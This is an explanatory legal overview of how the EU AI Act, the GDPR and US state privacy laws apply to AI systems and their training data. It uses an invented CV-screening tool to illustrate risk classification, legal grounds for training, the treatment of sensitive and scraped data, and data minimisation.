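# The EU AI Act, the GDPR and US state privacy laws: where their duties on AI systems and training data overlap, and where gaps remain

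## Which laws apply to an AI system in the EU and in the US states?

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence through two general statutes. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is a product-safety law whose requirements certain AI systems must meet before a company may sell or use them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the handling of information about people, whether or not AI is involved. The United States has no federal counterpart to either. In *Patchwork vs Framework*, Bowen and Lölfing find only policy statements, enforcement under older laws and voluntary technical guidance at the federal level; the rules that affect AI most come from the states. Nearly half the states have passed a general privacy law, and a few, including Colorado, have also passed AI statutes.

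Which of these laws apply to an AI system depends on where a company sells it, what the system does, whose data went into it and, in most US states, how big the company is. In an invented example, a company based in the EU, with 1,000 staff and a yearly turnover of €200 million, trains a tool that screens CVs. The training data consist of 2 million past job applications and 500,000 public profiles that the company scraped (collected automatically with software) from the web. The company builds the tool on another firm's language model and sells it to employers in Germany, California and Colorado. The Californian employer has $60 million in yearly revenue and 40,000 applicants a year.

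### The AI Act: product safety by risk class

The EU has long regulated toys, lifts and medical devices by making the manufacturer check the product against legal requirements, document the evidence, put a CE mark on the product and monitor it after sale. Bowen and Lölfing describe the AI Act as this method adapted to AI, with added protection for fundamental rights. A company therefore has to act before the system is used on any applicant or borrower.

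The AI Act's duties depend on a system's risk class. The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, emotion recognition at work. It imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift. Others are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement and migration. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency duties. For most other systems, the Act requires little beyond measures to support the AI literacy of staff.

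CV screening is clearly a listed use. A company can take a listed system out of the high-risk class by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts files into folders, but not if the system profiles people. A tool that scores applicants on their CVs does profile them, so the invented company's product is high-risk even if the company considers the risk insignificant.

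The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models, chiefly large language models, can perform many different tasks, and other firms build them into their products. Their makers must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though the duties are lighter for open-source models. Makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) have further duties on systemic risk.

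The Act divides its duties by what a company does with the system. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work. The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for risk management, checks on the training data, technical documentation, logging, accuracy, cybersecurity and a design that lets humans oversee the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the system performs. In the example, the firm behind the language model is the provider of a general-purpose model. The company with the CV tool is the provider of a high-risk system. It is also a downstream provider, the term *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) uses for a company that integrates another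 firm's model into its own product. The German employer is a deployer. If it put its own name on the tool or substantially modified it, it would take on the provider's duties.

The law firm Cooley notes that the AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. The Californian employer therefore falls under the Act when it screens applicants for a post in Berlin, but not when it screens applicants for jobs in Sacramento.

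Company size makes little difference under the AI Act, which has no revenue threshold but gives smaller firms lighter paperwork and lower caps on fines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the AI omnibus, extended several of these concessions to "small mid-caps", firms with fewer than 750 staff and at most €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. The invented company has 1,000 staff, so it is too large to qualify.

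### The GDPR: principles and rights for all personal data

According to Fazlioglu (2026) in *EU AI Act*, the AI Act regulates products and builds a concern for individual rights into its design duties, while the GDPR directly enshrines people's fundamental rights over their data. The GDPR applies whenever someone processes personal data, regardless of the AI system's risk class.

*Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if it doesn't include a name. An applicant number counts if the employer can trace it back to a CV, and so does a comment on a public forum if its author is identifiable. Processing covers nearly anything one can do with data, including collecting and storing it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, confirmed in the consultation draft of its *Guidelines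 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that the GDPR applies to scraping as soon as the scraper collects any personal data. The GDPR therefore covers all 500,000 public profiles in the example, along with the 2 million applications.

Once the GDPR applies, the organisation needs a legal ground for the processing, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override. The GDPR's principles also require it to use the data only for purposes compatible with the one it collected them for, to collect and keep no more than it needs, and to be able to prove to an authority that it complies. The people whose data it processes have rights including access, correction, erasure and objection.

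Most of these duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A *processor* handles data for a controller, under its instructions, and has fewer duties, mainly on security, records and contracts. The GDPR assigns these roles by a company's relation to each operation on data, whereas the AI Act assigns the roles of provider and deployer by its relation to a product. The two sets of roles therefore do not correspond, and one company can hold several at once.

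The company with the CV tool is a controller when it trains the tool, because it decides what data to use and for what purpose. When it later runs the tool on a German employer's applicants, on that employer's instructions, it is probably a processor and the employer is the controller. If it then keeps those applicants' CVs to train the next version, it is a controller again for that use. The EDPB insists on a case-by-case analysis of who is controller, joint controller or processor when a training set is created, and the labels in the parties' contract do not settle the matter.

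The GDPR applies to every organisation with an establishment in the EU, wherever the people in the data live. It also applies to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The invented company is based in the EU, so the GDPR protects a nurse in Denver whose profile the company scrapes as much as it protects a nurse in Dresden. The GDPR does not apply to the Californian employer when it recruits at home, but the employer's EU supplier still has a processor's duties when working for it.

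The AI Act and the GDPR apply alongside each other. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, in the wording the EU adopted in July 2026, leaves the GDPR untouched apart from two provisions. One permits the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where that is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The other concerns regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments under an authority's supervision. Complying with one law therefore does not guarantee compliance with the other. For example, a tool can pass every check in the AI Act and still rest on unlawfully collected data. It is less clear how the two sets of duties fit together in practice. The European Commission and the EDPB have been drafting joint guidelines on this, and in June 2026 the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that a first draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the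 year.

### State privacy laws: notice and opt-out

The US state privacy laws are consumer protection statutes. According to TeachPrivacy's *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), a guide by the law professor Daniel Solove, their definitions of personal data follow the GDPR's, but their basic approach differs. Nearly all of them rely on notice and choice. A company must tell people what it collects and why, and may then collect and use the data within broad limits, without the legal basis the GDPR requires. People can see, correct and delete their data under most of the laws, and can opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and certain kinds of profiling. Most states require prior consent only for sensitive data. It is therefore mainly up to individuals to act, and they can object only to processing they know about.

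Either 23 or 24 states have such a law, depending on whether Florida is counted. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, reports a count of 23 from the technology trade association CCIA, while the law blog Byte Back (2026) counts 24. According to Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws*, some counts leave Florida out because its law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Four of the laws date from 2026 and do not apply yet. They take effect on 1 January 2027 in Louisiana and Oklahoma, 1 May 2027 in Alabama and 1 January 2028 in Vermont (Venable, *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update*, 2026). Twenty state laws, including Florida's, are therefore in effect in December 2026.

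The state privacy laws all apply to companies outside the state that do business there or collect its residents' data, but most exempt small firms, with thresholds that vary widely. Delaware's law currently applies to companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 residents, and that threshold falls to 10,000 on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026). Louisiana's will cover any company with more than $25 million in revenue, however few residents' data it holds. Many states exempt non-profit organisations, and all exempt data that federal laws on health, education or finance already cover.

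Two other exclusions matter more for AI. Most of the laws do not count publicly available information as personal data, and most define a consumer as someone acting in a private or household capacity, which leaves out employees and job applicants. Colorado's general privacy law expressly excludes applicants. Most state privacy laws may therefore not cover the invented company's scraped profiles, because they were public, or its 2 million applications, because the people who wrote them were seeking work.

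California is the exception in covering employment data, which TeachPrivacy lists among the features that set the state apart. Its legislature once exempted staff and applicants from most of the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), but that exemption lapsed at the start of 2023. A job applicant in Los Angeles now has the same rights against an employer as a customer has against a shop, provided that the employer is a *business* under the CCPA.

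That word does the work of "controller" in California, but it is narrower. The law firm Baker Donelson summarises a business as a for-profit entity that collects Californians' personal information, directly or through an agent, and meets any one of three thresholds:

- **Revenue.** Gross revenue in the previous calendar year above a figure that rises with inflation. Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024) gives $26.625 million from January 2025. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, expects about $28 million for 2027. The agency has until 15 January 2027 to post the official figure, under *Cal. Civ. Code § 1798.199.95*.
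- **Volume.** Buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year.
- **Source of income.** At least half of yearly revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The CCPA's volume threshold covers buying, selling or sharing the data of 100,000 people, according to the statutory wording that the law firm Jackson Lewis quotes. Sharing here means passing data on for targeted advertising. Summaries often shorten all this to "processing", which is broader. An employer that only receives CVs does not buy, sell or share data, so the Californian employer in the example would not meet the volume test with its 40,000 applicants, or even with 400,000. It counts as a business under the CCPA because its revenue is $60 million, more than double the revenue threshold. A rival with the same tool but $20 million in revenue would have no CCPA duties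 to its applicants.

The company that makes the tool is also well above the revenue threshold. If it does business in California, it can count as a business when it uses Californians' data for its own training. When it screens applicants for the Californian employer under a suitable contract, it is a *service provider*, which is roughly what the GDPR calls a processor, and the employer remains answerable to the applicants.

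### Automated decisions in California and Colorado

California and Colorado have each adopted rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that apply from 1 January 2027. California's rules are regulations under the CCPA, so they bind only companies that meet that law's definition of a business. DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025) dates them to 23 September 2025. Colorado's rules are in a separate 2026 statute, which replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before that act applied. The 2026 statute has no size threshold and covers non-profits. It also covers hiring, where the state's general privacy law does not protect applicants.

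California and Colorado both regulate technology that processes personal data and helps make decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education or healthcare. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they differ on how large a part the technology must play. In California, it must substantially replace human decision-making, which means the business acts on the output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's threshold is lower, since the output only has to be a more than trivial factor that affects the outcome, and a tool that merely guides or assists a recruiter can qualify.

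Suppose a recruiter in California and another in Colorado each receive 400 applications, and the tool ranks them. If the recruiters read all 400 CVs with the ranking at hand and can ignore it, California's rules probably do not apply, but Colorado's do as long as the ranking sways the result. If they open only the top 50, the tool has in effect rejected 350 people by itself, which looks like a decision without human involvement even though a human chose whom to hire. An employer in California therefore needs to know how its recruiters use the ranking to tell whether the rules cover it.

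### What applies when

The AI Act's timetable changed in the summer of 2026. Under the original text, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. But the technical standards that show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities, so the Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the proposal as the AI part of a broader package, whose other main part, the data omnibus, would amend the GDPR and was still under negotiation in December 2026.

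According to Bowen and Lölfing, the Commission wanted the new start date to depend on a decision that the standards were ready. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred fixed dates. The two institutions failed to agree in April 2026, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and reached a deal on 7 May. The law firm Garrigues dates the Council's final adoption to 29 June and publication to 24 July. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

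The GDPR and the twenty older state privacy laws already apply in December 2026, so the table leaves out their start dates.

| Date | What starts to apply | Applying in December 2026? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: first bans, AI literacy | Yes | Bowen and Lölfing |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties for general-purpose AI models | Yes | Bowen and Lölfing |
| 1 January 2026 | California: duty to carry out risk assessments | Yes | DLA Piper |
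| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: general start date, including most transparency duties | Yes | European Union |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | Yes | European Union |
| 1 January 2027 | California and Colorado: rules on automated decisions | No | Zweifel-Keegan |
| 1 January 2027 | Privacy laws of Louisiana and Oklahoma; Delaware's amendments | No | *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* |
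| 1 May 2027 | Alabama's privacy law | No | Venable |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring | No | European Union |
| 1 January 2028 | Vermont's privacy law | No | Venable |
| 1 April 2028 | California: first risk-assessment submissions due | No | DLA Piper |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | No | European Union |

General-purpose models that were already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the CV tool is built on one of these models, that model may not come with full documentation yet.

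For the German employer, the postponement makes the GDPR the main check on the tool for now. The GDPR applies in full, while the AI Act's high-risk duties are a year away for both employer and provider, and possibly longer. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly; only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The European Union explains that once one unit has been lawfully sold, all later units of the same type and model are covered too. That wording suits products with a fixed design, such as lifts, better than software that its maker retrains every few months. It also gives the provider an obvious incentive to make its first German sale before December 2027 and then argue that each new version is only a small change.

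## When may personal data be used to train an AI model?

Training a model on personal data such as CVs or forum posts counts as processing under the GDPR, so a company needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Under the US state laws, a company that has given proper notice may generally train on the data it holds. It needs permission mainly when the data are sensitive or when training differs too much from the purpose the company originally disclosed.

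The AI Act adds no general legal basis for processing personal data. Under recital 63, it provides one only through specific provisions, such as the one on detecting and correcting bias.

Three of the GDPR's grounds (a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life and a public task) seldom help a private company that trains a model. The contract ground covers only the data use that a contract requires, and an employer can assess an application without training a model on it. Consent must be freely given, and people can withdraw it at any time. Job applicants can hardly feel free to refuse a request from the employer they want to work for, and a scraper has no contact with the people whose data it collects. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a law firm's summary of the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines, describes consent as "effectively off the table" for scraping at scale.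 Companies therefore usually rely on the remaining ground, legitimate interest.

### Legitimate interest in three steps

The EDPB applied this ground to AI models in December 2024, at the request of the Irish data protection authority, which supervises many of the large American technology companies in the EU. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), a company can rely on this ground only if it identifies a legitimate interest, shows that the processing is necessary for that interest, and establishes that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

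The interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative, according to Baker Botts' *European Data Protection Board Releases Opinion on the Use of Personal Data*. The EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot to assist users and detecting fraud. In October 2024, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is lawful, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' data to sponsors. The company with the CV tool could probably meet these requirements by stating its interest as "ranking applications for nursing jobs", but "developing AI products" would be too vague.

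Processing is necessary only if there is no less intrusive way to achieve its purpose. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* notes that the degree of intrusion may depend on whether the company has a direct relationship with the people in the data. If the company could train an equally good tool on anonymised or invented CVs, it would have to do so. This requirement also limits the amount of data, which the next section covers.

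The balancing step is the hardest to predict. The company weighs its own interest, and any benefit to users, against the effects on people's privacy, finances or freedom of expression. Much depends on what those people could reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, relevant factors include where the data came from, whether they were public, and whether people know their data are online. A paragraph in a privacy policy isn't enough to make people expect their data to be used for training.

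A company can tip the balance in its favour with safeguards such as replacing names with codes or letting people opt out before training starts. For scraping, the EDPB suggests leaving out certain kinds of data and certain sources by default, collecting only freely accessible pages, and deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible. Safeguards count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Keeping servers secure, for example, does not count, because a company must do that whatever its legal ground.

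Opinion 28/2024 therefore gives companies a method but does not determine the result. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in Euronews (2024) that the discretion the opinion leaves to national authorities could lead to inconsistent enforcement. The 2026 draft guidelines do not remove that discretion. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* points out that the EDPB wants each case assessed separately. The opinion also does not cover sensitive data or the use of old data for a new purpose, both of which are important to anyone with an archive of CVs.

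### The Cologne ruling on Meta's public posts

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the three steps to Meta's plan to train its AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Meta had announced that training would start on 27 May, and users could object through a form or make their posts private. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked for an interim injunction, which the court refused on 23 May (case 15 UKl 2/25).

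The judges accepted training AI as a legitimate purpose. They also found that using the posts was necessary, because training requires large amounts of data that nobody can anonymise reliably and completely. When balancing Meta's interests against those of the people affected, they relied partly on Opinion 28/2024. Meta was using only posts that search engines could also find, had announced its plan in 2024, had informed users in its apps, and had given them ways to keep their posts out. It had also committed to removing direct identifiers such as names, email addresses and postal addresses. The court recognised that the posts would include sensitive data and data about third parties and minors, but still decided in Meta's favour.

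The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large platforms. That law restricts combining a user's data from several services without consent. The court saw no such combination, because Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one unstructured training set without linking any individual user's posts.

The ruling helps companies that train on their own users' public posts, but it is a weak precedent. The court decided after a summary examination, as is usual in interim proceedings, and relied largely on Meta's own description of its safeguards. It did not refer any question to the Court of Justice, and its ruling does not bind the court in a full trial or courts in other member states. The facts were also unusually favourable to Meta, which could reach its users inside its own apps and offer them a button to object. A company that scrapes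 other people's websites usually cannot contact the people whose data it takes.

### Sensitive data in the training set

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal, for example, a person's ethnicity, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation. To use such data, a company needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a ground under Article 6, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions.

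This is a serious problem for scrapers, which collect sensitive data without looking for them, such as posts about back surgery on a gardening forum. The Court of Justice made the problem worse in July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority. The court held that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. Read literally, the ruling would make almost any large web scrape unlawful.

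One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It would apply to a politician's campaign page, but not to someone's post about a neighbour's illness.

The other way to limit the prohibition on processing sensitive data comes from a 2019 judgment on search engines, *GC and Others*. Four people had asked Google to remove links to pages containing sensitive data about them. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition applied to Google, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so in practice Google had to act when someone asked. The Cologne court applied the same reasoning to Meta's training set. As long as Meta was not targeting sensitive data about third parties, the prohibition would take effect only when an affected person asked for removal.

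In its draft guidelines of July 2026, the EDPB accepts that *GC and Others* can be relevant to sensitive data that a scraper collects incidentally and residually. But it expects more than the Cologne court did. The company must take measures in advance to prevent the collection and dissemination of such data, and must examine in each case whether the reasoning applies. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

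Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that the EDPB admits in the draft that a company may not know everything it has collected and that a model cannot easily unlearn what it has learned, yet does not always adjust its requirements accordingly. The criticism is fair for individual posts, since no filter will catch every mention of an illness, but it is weaker for whole sources, because a company can decide not to scrape a patients' forum.

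A company may also want sensitive data for a good reason. To find out whether a CV tool ranks applicants from an ethnic minority lower than others, someone has to know which applicants belong to that minority. The AI Act's exception for bias correction permits this, and the AI omnibus kept its standard of strict necessity. The original Article 10(5), which applied to providers of high-risk systems, set the conditions:

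- The provider must be unable to do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It must pseudonymise the data, limit access to them and keep other parties away from them.
- It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It must record why it needed them.

According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the changes the Commission proposed in 2025 could extend the exception beyond high-risk systems. The CV tool is high-risk, so its provider doesn't need the extension. But the exception covers only work on bias, so it doesn't allow the company to train the model on health data just because they predict how long people stay in a job.

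### The data omnibus: a written permission for AI training?

The law described so far rests on an EDPB opinion, a draft guideline and an interim ruling by one court. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR itself, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The necessity and balancing steps would remain, and companies would have to minimise the data, be transparent and give people an unconditional right to object. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that pseudonymised data would not count as personal for an organisation without the means to re-identify people.

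In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported Article 88c on condition that safeguards were in place (Agence Europe, 2026). They opposed the new definition, which Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, said "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

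In the Council, the member states' draft of 15 April 2026 dropped Article 88c, which was stricter than the authorities had asked for. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)* (2026), Denmark objected that it was difficult to see any real simplification left for AI. Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and by September a leaked draft contained the permission again, now as Article 88bis. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/2026.

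According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), Article 88bis would allow companies to process personal data without consent to develop and operate an AI system or model, on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal ground. A training set could contain sensitive data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

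The Council kept the definition of personal data but added an Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name and someone keeps the key. Such data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind the codes. If that third party passed the data to someone who could, the GDPR would apply again. A processor would always remain under the GDPR. This approach is in line with *EDPS v SRB*, a Court of Justice judgment of September 2025, which also made the status of the data depend on whether the recipient can identify the people.

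Article 25a will probably be of limited help to a buyer of CVs. A CV without a name still lists employers, dates and degrees, and an online search for that combination can often identify the person. The article doesn't help the company that holds the key linking CVs to names, because that company can identify everyone.

The privacy organisation noyb, led by Max Schrems, calls the Council's position "digital expropriation". According to noyb's *AI* (2026), companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they train or use AI, even if people had entered the data decades ago or had never been customers. The group says the safeguards only refer to duties that already apply to all processing. Teachers' unions make a similar argument in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). They criticise the leaked September draft for omitting the Commission's safeguards on children,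 data minimisation, transparency and objection, and fear a presumption in favour of AI that would disadvantage students and staff.

"Automatically" goes further than the text Cornelißen describes, because Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f), which includes the balancing test. The point about safeguards is stronger. The Commission's proposal would have let people object unconditionally. Under Article 21, a person has to object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons that override them. Someone who simply doesn't want to be in a training set would have had a clear right to object under the Commission's text, but would have a doubtful one under the Council's.

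Supporters of the change want certainty above all. In the IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), written while the permission was still missing, industry associations complained that the drafts recognised legitimate interest only in a recital, which could lead member states to interpret it differently. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) adds that recitals influence how courts read a law but are not binding as its articles are, and that the Council was leaving more of the substance to the EDPB.

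The wording of Article 88bis allows two readings, and only the one noyb fears seems likely to give companies the certainty they want. If companies must still pass the necessity and balancing steps in full, the article settles only that AI training can be a legitimate interest, which the EDPB accepted in 2024. Under the other reading, courts would take the article as a sign that the balance normally favours AI, which is what noyb objects to.

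Reports conflict on how Germany voted. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb writes that it passed with Germany's support. Most likely, Germany supported the AI clause but voted against the package as a whole. The German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen report concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not the AI clause. In September, noyb's *KI* (2026) had described German demands to go further and restrict people's rights to obtain information and corrections from AI companies.

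None of this is law yet. The Council can negotiate only once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl and Cornelißen expect in February 2027. Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility, and their joint draft report of June 2026 largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political camps in Parliament were still far apart in October. A company that trains a model in December 2026 must satisfy the three steps as they stand.

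### State laws: public information, sensitive data and new purposes

US state privacy laws exempt publicly available information, and the wording of each exemption determines how much scraped web data falls outside the law. The exemptions in California, Colorado and Virginia show how much this varies.

The California, Virginia and Colorado privacy laws all exclude information from government records and information that a company reasonably believes people have made public themselves. California (Civil Code section 1798.140) and Virginia also exclude information from widely distributed media, and information from someone to whom the person disclosed it without restricting the audience. Colorado's definition includes neither addition. If a former colleague writes about someone's career on a public blog, California and Virginia may treat the post as public information. The exemption is harder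 to claim in Colorado because the person described did not publish the post.

| | California | Colorado | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information people made public themselves | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Information from widely distributed media | Exempt | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Information passed on by someone the person told | Exempt, unless the person restricted the audience | Not mentioned | Exempt, unless the person restricted the audience |
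| Sensitive data | Right to limit certain uses | Prior consent | Prior consent |
| New, incompatible purpose | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| Job applicants | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The GDPR has no such exemption, so a company needs a legal ground even to use public posts. Their being public counts in the company's favour in the balancing step, as it did for Meta in Cologne.

Even in California, the exemption does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge, so a company that computes face templates from public profile photos is still subject to the law. Illinois has a separate consent law for biometric data. California's attorney general also concluded in 2022 that an inference about a person can be personal information even if it is drawn entirely from public sources, as long as the business uses it to build a profile. The law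 may therefore cover a score that a tool derives from a public CV even if the CV itself is exempt.

Colorado and Virginia require consent before any processing of sensitive data covered by their laws, including for training. California does not require consent and only lets consumers tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive data to certain purposes, such as providing the service they asked for. That right does not apply if the business isn't using the data to infer characteristics about them. Maryland is stricter than all three. A company there may collect sensitive data only if the data are strictly necessary for a product or service that the person has requested, even if the person consents to broader collection.

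A company that wants to train a model on data it already holds has to consider the purposes it disclosed earlier. In Colorado and Virginia, it needs consent for a purpose that is neither reasonably necessary to nor compatible with those purposes. California's regulations similarly require consent for a use outside the consumer's reasonable expectations, which depend on the consumer's relationship with the business, the kind of data, their source and what the business disclosed. These rules are the closest that the state laws come to the GDPR, which also restricts new purposes, although none of the three states requires a separate legal ground for a compatible purpose.

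None of these laws gives people a specific right to opt out of AI training. People can opt out of the sale of their data, so a company that sells a set of profiles to an AI developer has to respect those choices. That opt-out doesn't apply if the company trains its own model on the same profiles, because it isn't selling them.

### The past applications and the scraped profiles

The invented company's 2 million past applications are the harder part of its training data in the EU. Suppose nurses sent them to hospitals that used an earlier version of the company's software. The hospitals collected the applications to fill particular posts, so giving them to the company to train its own model is a new purpose. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, the hospitals must assess whether this purpose is compatible with the original one, considering the link between the purposes, the context, the nature of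 the data, the consequences for the applicants and the safeguards. The company, as controller for the training, also needs its own legitimate interest.

The link between applying for a job and training the model is weak, because a nurse who applied to one hospital did not expect the application to help rank strangers for other employers. The company has a reasonable case for using recent applications if the hospitals told applicants about the training, gave them time to object and removed names and contact details before handing over the files. Its case is poor if a hospital had promised applicants that it would use their data only for the vacancy they applied for, and the company would do better to leave those applications out.

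Sensitive data make training on CVs harder to justify. CVs regularly mention a disability, a church employer or work for a trade union, and in Germany they often include a photo. Since anyone who collects CVs knows this, the company can hardly describe such data as incidental. It would have to filter out the sensitive data before training or obtain explicit consent. Neither the reasoning of *GC and Others* nor the Council's proposed exception is a safe basis for keeping the data.

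The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines apply to the 500,000 scraped profiles because they cover data used to fine-tune an existing generative model for a specific purpose, and the company builds its tool on a language model. It helps the company that people publish professional profiles so that employers will find them. But people who expect a recruiter to read their profile don't necessarily expect it to train a product that might later rank them low. The company also lacks most of what helped Meta in Cologne, since it has no app in which to inform people and no existing relationship with them. It would need at least a prominent public notice, an opt-out that works before collection, and a rule against scraping sites that clearly oppose it. With these safeguards, legitimate interest is arguable for the profiles, though far from certain.

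The general privacy laws in Colorado and Virginia put few limits on the company's training, since they don't cover job applicants or most of the profiles. California's law also exempts most of the profiles, but it covers the applications. If the company received the applications as a service provider, the regulations let it use them internally to build or improve the services it provides to the employer, but not to perform services for another client. The most important open question for a company that sells the same tool to every employer is whether training a model on applications from all clients breaks this rule.

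Whatever the state laws allow, the company still needs a GDPR ground for its American data too, because it is based in the EU.

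## How much personal data may be collected and kept for training?

*Data minimisation* is the duty to collect, use and keep no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. Even a company with a legal ground for training on CVs is therefore not entitled to collect as many as it can find or keep them forever. How strict this duty is depends largely on who chooses the purpose, and the EU, most US states, California and Maryland all differ on this.

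### Four wordings of the duty

*Data Minimization's Substantive Turn* (Francis, 2025), a white paper for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares the US rules with one another and with the GDPR.

| Rule | The data must be | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(c) | "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" | A specified, explicit and legitimate purpose |
| Common state rule | "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" | The purposes the company disclosed |
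| California, Civil Code section 1798.100(c) | "reasonably necessary and proportionate" | The purpose of collection, or another disclosed purpose that fits the context |
| Maryland, section 14-4707 | "reasonably necessary and proportionate"; for sensitive data, "strictly necessary" | A product or service the person requested |

The GDPR's minimisation rule and the one common in US state laws are worded almost identically because US lawmakers adapted theirs from Article 5. Francis warns against assuming that they work alike. The GDPR requires a legal ground for processing personal data in addition to minimisation. The state laws don't require a legal ground, so a company can generally make a purpose permissible by disclosing it.

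Suppose a privacy notice states that a company uses CVs "to develop and improve our products, including AI". The common state rule measures the company's use of data against that stated purpose, and almost any CV could help improve some product. The same wording is too vague to count as a specified purpose under the GDPR.

Privacy advocates therefore argue that the common rule hardly limits anything, since few people read privacy notices. Its defenders reply that companies that must state their purposes in advance cannot stockpile data for uses they haven't thought of yet, and that the rule gives certainty to very different kinds of business. Their case is weakest for AI training, because a company can disclose it in one line and it can use almost any amount of data.

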